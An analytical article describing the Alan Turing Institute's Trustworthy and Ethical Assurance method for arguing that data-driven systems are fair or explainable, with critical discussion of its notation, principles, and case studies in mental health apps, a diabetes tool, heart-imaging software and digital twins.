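# The Alan Turing Institute's Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform

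## How safety cases were extended to ethical claims

Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) is a method for arguing, step by step and with evidence, that a data-driven system has an ethical property such as fairness or explainability. TEA is also the name of a free, open-source web tool in which project teams build these arguments as diagrams. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for research on AI and data science, developed both under Christopher Burr, building on his earlier work with his colleague David Leslie. The University of York collaborated, and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the UK government's technology department, gave input. In *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) use "data-driven" broadly to include both machine learning models and digital twins, which are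 virtual models that can predict a physical system's behaviour and take in new data from it.

In this field, assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating properties of a system so that others can judge whether to trust it. Bias audits and performance tests are both forms of assurance. TEA uses argument-based assurance, in which a team writes a document called an assurance case and gives it to someone else to examine. The document sets out a claim about the team's system, the reasons for believing the claim and the evidence for those reasons.

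### Safety cases and their notation

Assurance cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where failures can kill and regulators expect manufacturers to show their reasoning. The usual form in these industries is the safety case, an assurance case whose top claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An aircraft may be safe with a qualified pilot in fair weather and dangerous with an untrained one in a storm, so nobody can check a claim that it is safe unless the claim specifies the use and environment.

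Long safety arguments are hard to follow in prose. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing them. A GSN diagram has a goal at the top, which is GSN's term for a claim. A strategy beneath it explains how the argument divides that goal into narrower goals, and "solutions", or items of evidence, are at the bottom. Notes at the side record context, assumptions and justifications. Tim Kelly, whose 1998 York thesis shaped the field, had writers work from the top down. They state the goal and the basis for it, choose a strategy and state the basis for that, then elaborate the strategy until each branch ends in evidence.

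*Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) likens assurance case diagrams to a visual index because a reader can start from any claim and trace the documents that should support it. Kelly wanted both an argument and evidence because an argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without an argument is unexplained, a point repeated in the Alan Turing Institute's *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA*. A reader given only test reports has to guess what they jointly prove.

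Nothing in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is specific to safety. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK professional body, maintains the reference document for GSN. That document, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), presents GSN as a language for arguments in any domain.

### Why Burr and Leslie wanted something more

Leslie's 2019 guidance on AI ethics and safety for the UK public sector described good governance as a process of reflecting, acting and justifying. A year later, the Turing and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued joint guidance on explaining AI decisions. The ICO's *Annexe 5* to that guidance applied assurance cases to fairness. One sample claim is that a model's target variables, the quantities it learns to predict, do not reflect structural bias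 or discrimination. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) developed this into a full method, which they called ethical assurance. A later version, *Ethical assurance*, appeared in the 2023 volume of the journal *AI and Ethics*.

By then AI ethics had plenty of principles and a growing number of practical tools. Datasheets record where a dataset came from, and model cards summarise what a model is for and how well it performs. Burr and Leslie judge such tools useful but "nowhere near enough". They argue that audits and traceability checks come "a moment too late" and from outside the work they are supposed to govern. They also object that the tools are disorganised, with nothing to connect a completed template to a principle such as fairness. Their criticism reflects a view that ethical practice has to develop inside a project team through habits of reflection, whereas documentation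 protocols work from the outside in.

The point about the disorganised toolbox is the most persuasive. Burr and Leslie use datasheets and impact assessments as evidence in their own cases, so they object to such documents only when no overarching argument connects them. They also acknowledge that Miles Brundage and colleagues, whose 2020 survey of mechanisms for trustworthy AI they criticise, recommended argument-based assurance in an appendix. The view about habits is harder to support, because a team can fill in an assurance case at the end of a project as easily as a model card.

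Safety cases already supplied arguments, but Burr and Leslie thought their usual goal was too narrow. A power station, for example, can run safely and reliably while polluting the land around it. They also discuss an AI example, a reusable template by Francis Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli for arguing that a model is "sufficiently interpretable" in a given setting. In that template, interpretability matters because safe operation depends on it. York guidance from 2021 applied the same rule to machine learning in general by requiring developers to tie every safety requirement, including interpretability, to a safety outcome. Under this rule, a patient's wish to understand a recommendation before consenting to treatment is relevant to the argument only if safety depends on it.

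Burr and Leslie grant in a footnote that a broader notion of safety could include pollution. They object to how the term is used in practice, which tends to follow technical and legal standards. This is a claim about the habits of safety engineers, and an engineer who defines harm broadly enough could reject it.

### The elements of a case

The current set of elements, which the Turing team defines in the TEA Platform's *Element Types Guide*, stays close to GSN.

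| Element | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | States, at the top of the case, what the team wants to show | The model produces fair outcomes for all demographic groups |
| Context | Fixes the conditions under which a claim holds | Only clinicians with two days' training operate the system |
| Strategy | Groups property claims into one line of argument and asserts nothing itself | Argue stage by stage, from data collection to monitoring |
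| Property claim | Makes a narrower, testable statement about the project or the system | Training data include representative samples from every group |
| Evidence | Supports a property claim with a document or result | A dated fairness audit |
| Assumption | Names something the argument takes as true without direct evidence | Data in use will resemble the training data |
| Justification | Gives the reason why a claim or strategy belongs in the argument | Stakeholder workshops chose the fairness metrics |

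A property claim must be falsifiable, because a claim that no finding could count against cannot support the case. Property claims can support other property claims. Evidence attaches only to property claims, so a team cannot attach a report directly to the goal and leave the reader to supply the steps between. GSN treats every claim as a goal, whereas the Turing team separates the goal claim from the property claims to make the ethical deliberation easier to see. Burr and Leslie accepted a less expressive notation than GSN so that people without engineering training could take part.

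### Reflecting, acting and justifying

Ethical principles alone do not determine what a team should build. Burr and Leslie borrow from principlism, a school of bioethics in which principles give reasons for an action, but other reasons can outweigh them. Respect for autonomy, for example, has different implications for a chatbot that teaches children than for one that helps to assess people with mental health disorders. A team therefore has to specify what each principle means for its own project, and Burr and Leslie want it to do so with the people the system will affect.

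To show where this work falls, they divide a project into design, development and deployment, and split these stages into thirteen typical tasks. Design covers planning the project, formulating the problem, and collecting and exploring data. Development covers preparing the data and choosing, training, testing and reporting on the model. In deployment, the team builds the model into a larger system, trains users, monitors performance, and eventually updates or retires the model. They draw this project lifecycle model as a spiral because retiring one model often leads to planning the next.

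Several of these tasks raise ethical questions even though they look purely technical. A team that predicts which children are "at risk" must pick something measurable to stand for risk, such as whether a child enters care within six months of a visit from child protection services. Whether that is a reasonable substitute is an ethical question that arises before anyone trains a model.

The cycle of reflecting, acting and justifying runs across the whole lifecycle. The team reflects on which goals matter and which properties the system would need to meet them. It then acts to secure those properties, producing documents that justify its claims. For example, an impact assessment at the planning stage shapes the project and later serves as evidence. Kelly had already proposed that a safety argument should evolve through preliminary, interim and operational versions. Burr and Leslie turn this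 sequence into a loop, arguing that social expectations of a system change after its release.

### One case, built step by step

Burr and Leslie illustrate the method with a hypothetical hospital tool. The tool uses patients' symptoms and physiological measurements to predict each patient's risk of deteriorating, and advises the clinician on triage. The imagined team worries that the tool could distribute health outcomes unfairly, and recognises that patients cannot give informed consent to a decision nobody can explain. It therefore makes fairness the main goal and explainability a supporting one.

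"This decision support tool is fair" is too vague to be a goal claim because it leaves unclear which notion of fairness the team has in mind. A better claim is that use of the tool helps to advance health equity. Burr and Leslie settle on a more specific version, that use of the tool by healthcare professionals in a formal healthcare setting can help to advance health equity. Context elements then describe the algorithm and define health equity. The team could use the World Health Organization's definition, which Burr and colleagues quote in their 2024 report: health is equitable when no group has worse health than another for reasons that are unfair and that society could avoid or correct.

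Next the team checks the lifecycle for threats to that goal and finds diagnostic access bias at the data analysis stage. Some people live far from a clinic or cannot take the time to attend, so hospital records omit them or misstate how common a disease is among them, and a model trained on those records reproduces the error. The team consults clinical experts and social care workers who know the site the data came from. It can then write a property claim that a panel of experts independently assessed the dataset to ensure that the team had minimised the effect of bias before developing the model.

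This sentence contains two claims, that the consultation took place and that it worked. Minutes and a report from the panel would show that it took place. The team would need further evidence that it had minimised the bias, such as a comparison of the dataset with the population the hospital serves. Burr and Leslie say that the claim is not enough to support the goal, and that the team needs further claims, for instance about which kinds of bias the panel examined. One document can support several of these claims. In their example, each claim cites the relevant section of an equality impact assessment from the start of the project.

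Evidence alone does not fully justify a claim. Suppose the team claims that its model gives fair outputs because it trained the model under a particular fairness constraint, a mathematical condition on how predictions may differ between groups. The team offers the training results as evidence, but the reader still has to accept that the constraint is reliable and appropriate in this case.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such a link a warrant. In Burr and Leslie's example, a knock at the door is evidence that your friend has arrived only if you were expecting your friend at about that time. Writers often leave the warrant unstated, according to UTSA's writing guide *Toulmin Model of Argumentation*. Burr and Leslie made it a separate element, between the claim and the evidence, so that teams would have to write it out. For the triage tool, the warrant they suggest is that a representative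 group of stakeholders and experts chose the constraint, after deliberation, as the best expression of fairness for the project. Their deliberation answers whether the constraint is appropriate, but not whether it works reliably, which is a technical question.

TEA currently has no warrant element. The TEA Platform's draft *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform Standard* (April 2024) listed only goal claims, property claims, strategies, evidence and context. The current guide also includes assumptions and justifications, which together can serve most of the warrant's purpose. Its sample justification, that the team chose its fairness metrics based on stakeholder workshops, gives the same kind of reason as the 2021 warrant for the triage tool. Its sample assumption, that training data match the data in use, supports the inference from a good test result to a claim about performance in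 a hospital.

A team can attach an assumption or a justification to a goal claim, a strategy or a property claim, but not to evidence or to the link between evidence and claim. The guide also defines a justification as a reason for including an element, not as a reason why the evidence proves a claim. A team can therefore complete a case without explaining why its evidence supports its claims, which the warrant was meant to prevent.

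### The SAFE-D principles

A team unsure which ethical goals to consider can start with the Turing group's five SAFE-D principles: sustainability, fairness, accountability, explainability and data stewardship. The Open Source Initiative's *Operationalising the SAFE-D principles for Open Source AI* traces them to Leslie's 2019 work. The fullest definitions are in the Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a guide for the Department for Business and Trade.

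Sustainability there concerns the harm a system may do long after its release. Fairness covers unlawful discrimination and wider questions of justice, such as whether a community regards a technology as disproportionately harmful to it. Accountability requires clear roles and a record of how the team reached its decisions. Explainability concerns whether people can explain the behaviour of the whole system, which depends on its users and interface as well as the model. Data stewardship covers the quality of a dataset at a given moment and the record of how the dataset has changed.

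Principles such as fairness are still too broad to test, so the Turing team divides each one into core attributes, such as bias mitigation for fairness. These attributes can serve as strategies in an assurance case. For example, a goal claim about fairness branches into a line of argument about bias mitigation, which contains claims that somebody could check.

In SAFE-D, safety is a core attribute of the sustainability principle. The 2023 guide uses a variant, SSAFE-D, that lists safety as a separate sixth principle. The content is nearly the same, but a team using SSAFE-D would be more likely to give safety its own goal claim. Teams do not have to use either list. The Alan Turing Institute describes TEA as neutral about goals, and a team can use it to argue only that a system is reliable.

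Burr and colleagues use an imaginary diagnostic tool to show why the choice of goal matters. Its developers measure an average accuracy of 98% and conclude that the tool is safe to deploy in a clinical pathway. But if 98 of 100 patients belong to one group and two to another, the tool could be right about everyone in the larger group, wrong about both patients in the smaller one, and still be 98% accurate. Average accuracy cannot reveal this problem because a group that makes up 2% of the test set can lower the average by at most two percentage points, even if the tool is wrong about every member.

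Two patients are too few to establish a failure rate, so it would be sensible to test the tool on many more people from the smaller group. In an assurance case, the developers would replace a property claim about average accuracy with one about accuracy in every group, which would make the missing evidence obvious. A careful safety engineer might have demanded the same thing. Burr and colleagues use the example to show that safety and fairness are intertwined, and it supports that conclusion better than the 2021 argument that safety is too narrow. A fairness goal does give developers a standing reason to check which groups the tool is safe for.

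### Three objections

Burr and Leslie anticipated that companies might use ethical assurance for ethics-washing, which means using ethical language to make a harmful product look acceptable. They find it unsatisfying to reply that people can misuse any tool. They argue that an assurance case opens its argument to criticism, so weak arguments are more likely to be noticed, and that a team will struggle to be superficial if it must document how its actions connect to its justifications at every stage.

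This relies on a reader outside the company who can see the case and its evidence, and who has the skill and time to check them. Burr and Leslie concede elsewhere in the paper, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that many people find such checking hard and that intellectual property rights can restrict access to the information it needs. A case with a complete structure can also have poor content. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case*, specifies what a case must contain but sets no requirements for the quality of the contents. An independent review found that the safety case for an RAF Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006 had become paperwork. The Alan Turing Institute warns in its documentation that a team can unintentionally overlook a property that matters to one group of users. The diagram would not show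 that a claim about that property was missing.

The method may also be too demanding for small companies and public bodies. Burr and Leslie reply that "No one said ethics was easy", but also that a case reuses documents regulation already requires, that low-risk projects need only a short record of their reflection, and that reusable templates known as argument patterns will reduce the work. But they also hold that the best patterns emerge from many existing cases, so early adopters will have few to use. A team must also judge its project to be low-risk before it has done the analysis that might show otherwise. Burr and colleagues made much the same point in 2024 against risk-based regulation, warning that "low-risk doesn't mean no risk". Nor can templates do the most demanding work, which is bringing in stakeholders and deliberating with them. The UK government's page on the method, *Trustworthy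 and Ethical Assurance Platform*, states that a case may take significant time and organisational capacity, which can be a barrier for large or distributed teams.

The last objection is that an ethical assurance case never proves its conclusion. New evidence or a stakeholder who rejects the goal can overturn it. Burr and Leslie call this a feature, because many social effects appear only after deployment, so nobody could justifiably promise certainty, and because the public has a reason to take part in an argument that stays open. This is a convincing account of ethical argument, but it gives little help to a hospital that must decide this month whether to switch the tool on.

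The hospital needs to know how much confidence the case deserves now. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), who work mainly on safety and security cases, argue that no single number can express this and that an assessor should weigh the positive support for a claim, the negative perspectives on it and any remaining doubts. TEA offers less guidance, since the TEA Platform glossary lists relevance, reliability and sufficiency as criteria for judging evidence but does not specify how much is sufficient. Safety engineers can appeal to the rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, and to industry norms about what is practicable, but Burr and Leslie say it is unclear whether such an approach carries over to ethics.

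The notation also does little to support this openness. Version 3 of the GSN standard added dialectic argument, which allows a diagram to show a counter-claim beside the claim it challenges. TEA has no such element. Critics can comment on part of a case, according to the TEA Platform's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, but their comments do not become part of the argument.

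## Three healthcare cases: mental health apps, a diabetes tool and heart imaging

In 2022 the Turing team applied the method to digital mental healthcare, which ranges from wellbeing apps and chatbots to software that advises psychiatrists. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a programme of the national funder UK Research and Innovation, funded the project. *Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare* (Burr and Powell, 2022) describes a "culture of distrust" around these products. Many health apps fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, so the medicines regulator does not oversee them. The NHS's criteria for assessing digital products covered clinical safety, data protection, security and interoperability, but not fairness or explainability.

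The project had no system of its own to assure. Participants discussed four invented ones: a peer-support forum that flags users at risk, a phone service that locks people out of apps they overuse, a tool that analyses a patient's speech and advises the psychiatrist, and a virtual reality system for treating conditions such as social anxiety.

### What the workshops found

Burr and Powell interviewed student welfare managers at ten universities and held workshops with 25 students. They invited 39 regulators, policy-makers, developers and researchers to two further workshops in May 2022, and 30 came. In July the McPin Foundation, a mental health research charity, led sessions for 20 people who had used such technologies or cared for someone who had. The Alan Turing Institute's *Appendix* acknowledges that the choice of participants introduced selection bias. All ten universities were in the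 top 20 of a league table, and the 39 invitations relied partly on existing relationships.

The university interviews tested whether an institution's duty of care to its students could serve as a goal claim, but the duty was too unclear. Managers described it mainly in legal terms, but one doubted that there was "any clarity within the sector" about what it required. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying Trustworthy Assurance* includes their accounts of buying software, which suggest that an explicit argument would have helped. One manager recalled colleagues approving a product around a table after a slick presentation. Another said that universities were paying heavily for an online support service that students hardly used, and did not want to look bad by dropping it.

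In the second May workshop, two groups tried to build assurance cases for the psychiatrist's speech-analysis tool. One argued for fair outcomes for patients. The other chose the goal of supporting psychiatrists' professional judgement, because its members feared that junior doctors would defer to the software. As evidence, this second group proposed extra mentoring from a senior colleague and positive self-evaluation by the user. Self-evaluation would be weak evidence, since people who defer too readily to software may not notice it.

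Neither group finished, which the Alan Turing Institute's *Co-Designing Trustworthy Assurance* attributes to the time limit, participants' unfamiliarity with the method, and the difficulty people from different professions had agreeing on a goal. More training would ease the first two problems, but probably not the third.

Fifteen people answered a survey afterwards. Thirteen agreed or strongly agreed that the method would help to identify ethical risks, twelve agreed or strongly agreed that it would help to show others that a product is trustworthy, and nobody disagreed. The published breakdown by profession adds up to 13 answers for one question and 17 for the other, so it doesn't show whether regulators were less keen than developers. The respondents had also only just learned the method from the people who designed it.

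In written comments, a developer thought the method so open-ended that it would be hard to compare cases from different manufacturers. A policy-maker pointed to equality impact assessments that had become "little more than a tickbox exercise". Others worried about deadlines, overlap with existing NHS requirements and the lack of commercial reward. The Turing team conceded that it had no theory of how organisations would adopt the method, and suggested that public bodies could require an assurance case from companies bidding for contracts.

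The McPin sessions dealt with assurance only indirectly. Participants judged sample claims from a fictional development team and said what evidence would reassure them. Many distrusted the technology and its sellers, and disliked having to consent to privacy policies that left them uninformed. One had accepted online therapy only because the waiting list for counselling was two years long. Several feared that face-to-face care would become harder to get as services moved online.

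### The fairness pattern

Burr and Powell drew two argument patterns from these discussions, one for fairness and one for explainability. The goal claim of the fairness pattern is that using a named system in a named context promotes fair outcomes and creates equitable impacts that complement the goals of the people it affects. Safety cases usually leave blanks for the system and its context of use, and this pattern adds one for stakeholders, so a team has to identify them. Four property claims support the goal, each with narrower claims beneath it.

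| Line of argument | Property claim | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| Bias mitigation | The team has identified, evaluated and mitigated relevant biases | Mitigation is proportionate to the risk; the team explains why it left any bias unmitigated |
| Non-exclusion | Use of the system does not create unfair digital exclusion | All stakeholders can use the system; non-digital services remain a real option |
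| Non-discrimination | The system neither worsens existing discrimination nor creates new harms | The team understands the relevant inequalities; an assessment of discriminatory harms informed the design; the use of data does not perpetuate stigma; the chosen statistical definition of fairness is the best for the context; the model does not discriminate between subgroups that stakeholders helped to define |
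| Equitable impact | Use of the system promotes sustainable and equitable mental health goals | The system supports autonomous decisions; it avoids creating dependencies that limit users; it improves outcomes for the most vulnerable |

Two more lower-level claims in the pattern are that transparent data governance ensures accountability and informed consent, and that everyone affected finds the system's purpose acceptable.

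The equitable impact argument sets the highest standard. Burr and Powell distinguish negative duties, such as not discriminating, from positive duties to bring about good outcomes, especially for the worst off. An app that harmed nobody but helped only a few confident users could satisfy the non-discrimination argument and still fail this one. To show that an app improves outcomes for the most vulnerable, a company would need long-term clinical evidence, which Burr and Powell say is scarce for mental health apps. The claim about non-digital services is also hard for a developer to support, because the health service determines whether patients can still see a therapist in person.

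The explainability pattern has two branches, one about process (how the team designed and governed the system) and one about outcomes (why the system produced a particular result). Its four lines of argument cover transparency and accountability, responsible project governance, informed and autonomous decision-making, and sustainable impact. The clearest example of a workshop changing a pattern's content is this pattern's claim that a statement about funding and conflicts of interest is accessible. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* traces the claim to the participants with lived experience, one of whom had asked "Who holds the purse strings?"

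Neither pattern specifies what evidence to provide. Burr and Powell argue that suitable evidence depends on the technique, users and setting, and that many of the necessary standards did not yet exist. That is reasonable, but the patterns only partly address the developer's complaint about comparison, because two manufacturers could use the same pattern to make identical claims, one based on a large trial and the other on a short internal memo.

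The UK government published the project as an AI assurance case study, titled *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies*. It lists benefits such as clearer communication and better project management. These are expectations, since the project produced two templates and some unfinished exercises, but no assurance case for a real product.

### The hypertension tool

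In the next project, a collaboration with the University of York, Burr and colleagues applied the method to two real systems, a diabetes tool and heart-imaging software. The project formally began in April 2023, according to the university's *Trustworthy Assurance for Autonomous Systems*. Both systems were still in development, so the results illustrate how a team would build a fairness case and are not complete assurance cases.

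York researchers built the diabetes tool to predict whether a person with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of developing high blood pressure (hypertension) before their next review. The doctor sees the prediction and makes the decision. The data came from Connected Bradford, a collection of health records from the Bradford area. The developers started with 476,000 records of patients with type 2 diabetes, selected 42,000 for training and testing, and kept the 20 variables that appeared most often, such as body mass index (BMI) and blood cell counts. They trained four models (a naïve Bayes classifier, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine) and combined their predictions with another statistical model.

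The goal claim is that the tool is fair when used for this purpose. Burr and Leslie had rejected this kind of wording as too vague in 2021, and here the supporting claims have to specify what "fair" means. To find those claims, the team asked a question about fairness at each of the twelve stages of the project lifecycle. For example, the question at the data analysis stage is whether the team identified and mitigated biases in the data, and at the testing stage it is how the team set its benchmarks.

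These questions led to several choices that a fairness case would have to defend, including how to handle gaps in the records. Where a patient's BMI was missing, the developers filled in the average from patients who had one. If that average is 31 and the patient's true BMI is 40, the model may understate the patient's risk. If gaps are more common among people who seldom see a doctor, the errors will mostly affect them. Burr and colleagues do not say that this happened, but they say that developers can handle missing data in many ways, with different consequences for fairness, and should justify their choice in the case.

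The cut from 476,000 records to 42,000 raises a similar problem. A model trained on the smaller set may work badly for some patients if the selection left out particular ages or communities. A fairness case could address this by comparing the selected patients with the other 434,000.

The developers measured performance with accuracy and Cohen's kappa, the default metrics in Caret, a package for the programming language R. Kappa corrects accuracy for chance. It equals (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed rate of agreement between predictions and outcomes, and e is the rate expected by chance. If 80% of patients will not develop hypertension, a model that labels everyone low risk is 80% accurate even though it can't distinguish between patients. Its kappa is zero because chance agreement is also 80%. However, when calculated over all patients together, neither metric shows whether the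 tool works worse for one group than for another.

The developers also followed convention in choosing their models, which were among the most common in diabetes research. Burr and colleagues say this is not inherently unfair, but a model's popularity is not a reason to think it fair. The developers had better support for their choice of variables, because a clinician checked at several points that these matched what doctors use to assess the risk. The developers also calculated how much each variable contributed to the predictions, which helps explain them.

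Testing each group separately would fill the most obvious gap, but *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) argues that statistics alone cannot establish fairness. Its main example is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants high risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides used a recognised measure of fairness, but such measures often cannot all be met at once, so someone has to choose between them and give reasons.

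Developers can also game a fairness measure. Statistical parity requires a system to give a favourable result at the same rate in every group. Developers of a hiring system can meet it by adding one woman to the shortlist for every man, without asking why the model ranked women lower. For the hypertension tool, parity could be harmful. If one group develops hypertension more often, equal rates of "high risk" predictions would miss cases in that group or raise false alarms in the other.

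Kaas and colleagues also object that most work on fairness considers only the person who receives the prediction. Their questions about deployment concern problems for the doctor that testing the model's predictions would not reveal. They ask whether a doctor should treat the tool's output as the opinion of a junior or senior colleague, and what happens to a doctor who overrules the tool and turns out to be wrong. If nobody settles this in advance, the doctor may take the blame for a fault in the whole system. Expecting doctors to monitor the tool's performance could also be unfair unless they get time or pay for it, and they may not see enough of its results to notice a decline.

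This is a persuasive argument for a wider definition of fairness. It is a weaker demonstration of the method, because the developers had already chosen and trained their models. Kaas and colleagues insist that fairness work should begin before anyone collects data, but their example uses the questions to review past decisions. They do not report that the developers changed the tool as a result.

### The heart-scar tool

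CemrgApp is open-source software for analysing heart images, made by researchers, engineers and clinicians. The whole application was too large for a first attempt, so the team chose one component, the Scar Quantification Tool. It works on a type of MRI scan in which scarred heart tissue appears brighter than healthy tissue. A neural network outlines the left atrium, the heart's upper left chamber. The software then builds a 3D model of the atrium and colours each region by the amount of scar. Scarring plays a part in abnormal heart rhythms.

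The goal claim is that CemrgApp's design and development ensure "fair and equitable use and impact". A context element specifies that trained healthcare professionals will use the tool to support diagnosis and decision-making. CemrgApp was purely a research tool at the time, so the case concerns a future clinical use.

The wider project had already set fairness as the goal. The CemrgApp team discussed what fairness meant for the tool, looked for practical problems such as unrepresentative data, and then used four core attributes of fairness as strategies. It wrote one or two property claims under each strategy.

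| Core attribute | Property claim | Evidence or action so far | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias mitigation | The tool reduces variation between operators, which limits cognitive bias | A reproducibility study | Reassessment as the software changes |
| Diversity and inclusivity | Its images help patients to take part in decisions | None | Surveys, focus groups or comparisons of designs |
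| Diversity and inclusivity | The interface is intuitive and follows best practice | An operating protocol written with clinicians | Formal usability tests with representative users |
| Equitable impact | The tool is open-source and easy for clinicians to access | The public code and its licence | The team named nothing further |
| Equitable impact | It runs without expensive computing | None | A suitable metric |
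| Non-discrimination | It does not discriminate between patient groups, and results are consistent across users with different training | Input data that were 42% female | Accuracy for other groups, and diverse data to measure it |

The first claim has the best support. Clinicians read these scans inconsistently because no standard protocol exists. In the study, the tool gave consistent results both between users and when the same person repeated the assessment, and it was more reproducible than assessment by eye. Burr and colleagues infer that the tool actively minimises existing biases, which goes too far, because a reproducible tool can still underestimate scarring in every woman's scan. They partly acknowledge this when they say that standardisation is valuable only if it also makes diagnosis more accurate. The result also depends on operators having been trained.

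There was no evidence for the claim about patients. The claim is plausible because a coloured model of a patient's heart is easier to discuss than a grey scan, but nobody had asked patients whether it helped. The team suggested measuring how many questions patients ask or how long they take to decide. These numbers would be hard to interpret, because a patient may ask more questions out of either interest or confusion. Surveying patients on what they understood would be more direct. Setting out the claim did at least reveal the gap and prompt the team to plan a study.

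Open-source access raises a different problem, because the evidence for it is conclusive but its relevance to fairness is in doubt. The code is on GitHub, a site for sharing software, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Burr and colleagues grant that the link to equitable impact "may not seem immediately clear", and reply that healthcare providers do not have equal access to software. Free software removes one cost, but a hospital still needs the scanner, the contrast agent and trained staff. If only wealthy hospitals have these, a free tool could widen the gap between their patients and everyone else's. The claim supports fairness only alongside other claims about who can use the tool and which patients benefit.

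The team's own experience adds to this doubt. It hoped to collect feedback through GitHub, which is open to everyone in principle, but few users reported problems there, possibly because they preferred email to creating and managing an account.

The non-discrimination claim is the closest to what most people mean by fairness, and it is poorly supported. Balancing men and women in the input data was sensible, particularly as women are under-represented in heart data, but it does not show that the tool is equally accurate for both. The team had not yet validated accuracy for groups such as older people and those with other illnesses, and reported that suitable data are expensive and that data-sharing agreements can be an obstacle. The developers also keep adjusting the neural network as new labelled scans arrive, so each update could introduce a bias that earlier tests would not have caught.

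The published diagram contains three items of evidence: the reproducibility study, the operating protocol, and the code with its licence. None of them is direct evidence of whether the tool works equally well for different patients. Burr and colleagues call the case "clearly incomplete", but say the exercise helped a team new to assurance cases reflect and learn the method. The benefit is modest but believable, although the claim rests on the project's own account.

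### Lifecycle stages or core attributes

The two teams looked for claims in different places. The diabetes team went through the project stage by stage and found decisions that its developers had made by habit, such as filling gaps in the data with averages. This also led the team to consider deployment, including the burden on doctors. The team ended up with a long list of questions but little to show how the answers would combine into an argument that the tool is fair.

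Starting from core attributes gave the heart-imaging team's argument a clear structure. The risk is that a team fills each heading with whatever its system already offers, and the open-source claim looks like an example of this. In a review by stages, the CemrgApp developers would have faced questions about where their scans came from and who labelled them. Similarly, the diabetes team would have been more likely to make a claim about accuracy in each patient group if it had worked from a non-discrimination heading.

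Burr and colleagues leave open whether the two approaches can be fully integrated, or whether one is preferable for a given project. A team could use the stages to identify its decisions and the attributes to organise the resulting claims, but decisions and claims would not match one to one. Filling gaps in the data with averages affects both bias mitigation and non-discrimination, while a claim that a tool treats groups equally depends on data, training and monitoring together. The mental health pattern already partly mixes the two approaches, since its headings are attributes but several of its claims refer to data collection, design or testing.

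## Two digital twin cases: UK airspace and the heart

The two medical tools changed only when their developers updated them. A digital twin can take in data from its physical system while in use, so last month's test results may not describe the twin running today. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) point out in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that checks on live predictions always come late, because a team must wait to see what happened. The team could extrapolate from past performance, but it would have to justify doing so.

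A twin can also have several uses, and an error that is harmless in one may be serious in another. Some twins inform the decisions of AI agents, programs that choose actions for themselves. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear whether to assure a twin and its agents separately or together, since the combination might behave in ways that tests of either part would not reveal.

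### The 2024 scoping project

From March to September 2024, the Turing team explored these problems in a project called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins (TEA-DT). Its partners included the University of York and the Digital Twin Hub, a UK network for people who build and use twins. The Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* lists three aims: developing the TEA platform, showing how teams could put the Gemini Principles into practice, and involving practitioners through real twins in health, infrastructure and the natural environment.

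The Centre for Digital Built Britain published the Gemini Principles in December 2018 to guide a planned national digital twin. There are nine, under three headings:

- **Purpose:** public good, value creation and insight
- **Trust:** security, openness and quality
- **Function:** federation (the ability of twins to connect with each other), curation and evolution

In TEA, a team can use one of these principles as the goal of an assurance case. The planning notes in the Alan Turing Institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance* also match them to the SAFE-D principles, for example pairing quality with data stewardship and public good with sustainability and fairness. In a short argument sketched in the notes, a team uses standardised protocols for querying its data, which makes the system more interoperable and so promotes openness and federation. The argument is stronger for federation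 than for openness, because a team can adopt a standard protocol and still refuse access to outsiders.

About 45 researchers and developers helped draft three argument patterns, according to the project note *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*: one for explainable twins in health, one for safe and fair twins in infrastructure, and one for accurate twins of the natural environment. The Digital Twin Hub's *Navigating trust and ethics in the digital twin landscape* describes a joint event in September 2024 where participants practised the method on the quality principle.

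The project also surveyed practitioners through newsletters and social media. The Alan Turing Institute's *Survey Methodology and Information* reports 50 responses, 33 of them from the UK. Three respondents worked in healthcare and one in aviation.

According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Analysis of Survey Results*, 68% of respondents carried out assurance in-house, mostly without specialist teams. They concentrated on technical and economic performance and gave much less attention to ethical and legal properties. Of the respondents, 72% said their organisation had no established definition or framework for a trustworthy and ethical digital twin, and 64% explained their assurance work to others verbally in meetings.

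Most respondents rated every Gemini Principle very or extremely relevant, but many found the principles only moderately valuable in practice. "It is hard to objectively measure public good," one wrote. 48% thought a tool for argument-based assurance would increase trust in their digital twins, 38% were interested but wanted to know more, and 14% saw no value in it. Respondents most often asked for a demonstration of value that would justify the work of building an assurance case.

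This suggests a gap in practice, although people who answer a survey about assurance are probably more interested in it than most. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins (TEA-DT)*, the project also aimed to gather "demonstrable evidence on the impact and barriers" of the platform. The survey identified barriers but could not measure impact, because respondents described what they expected from such a tool, not what happened when they used one.

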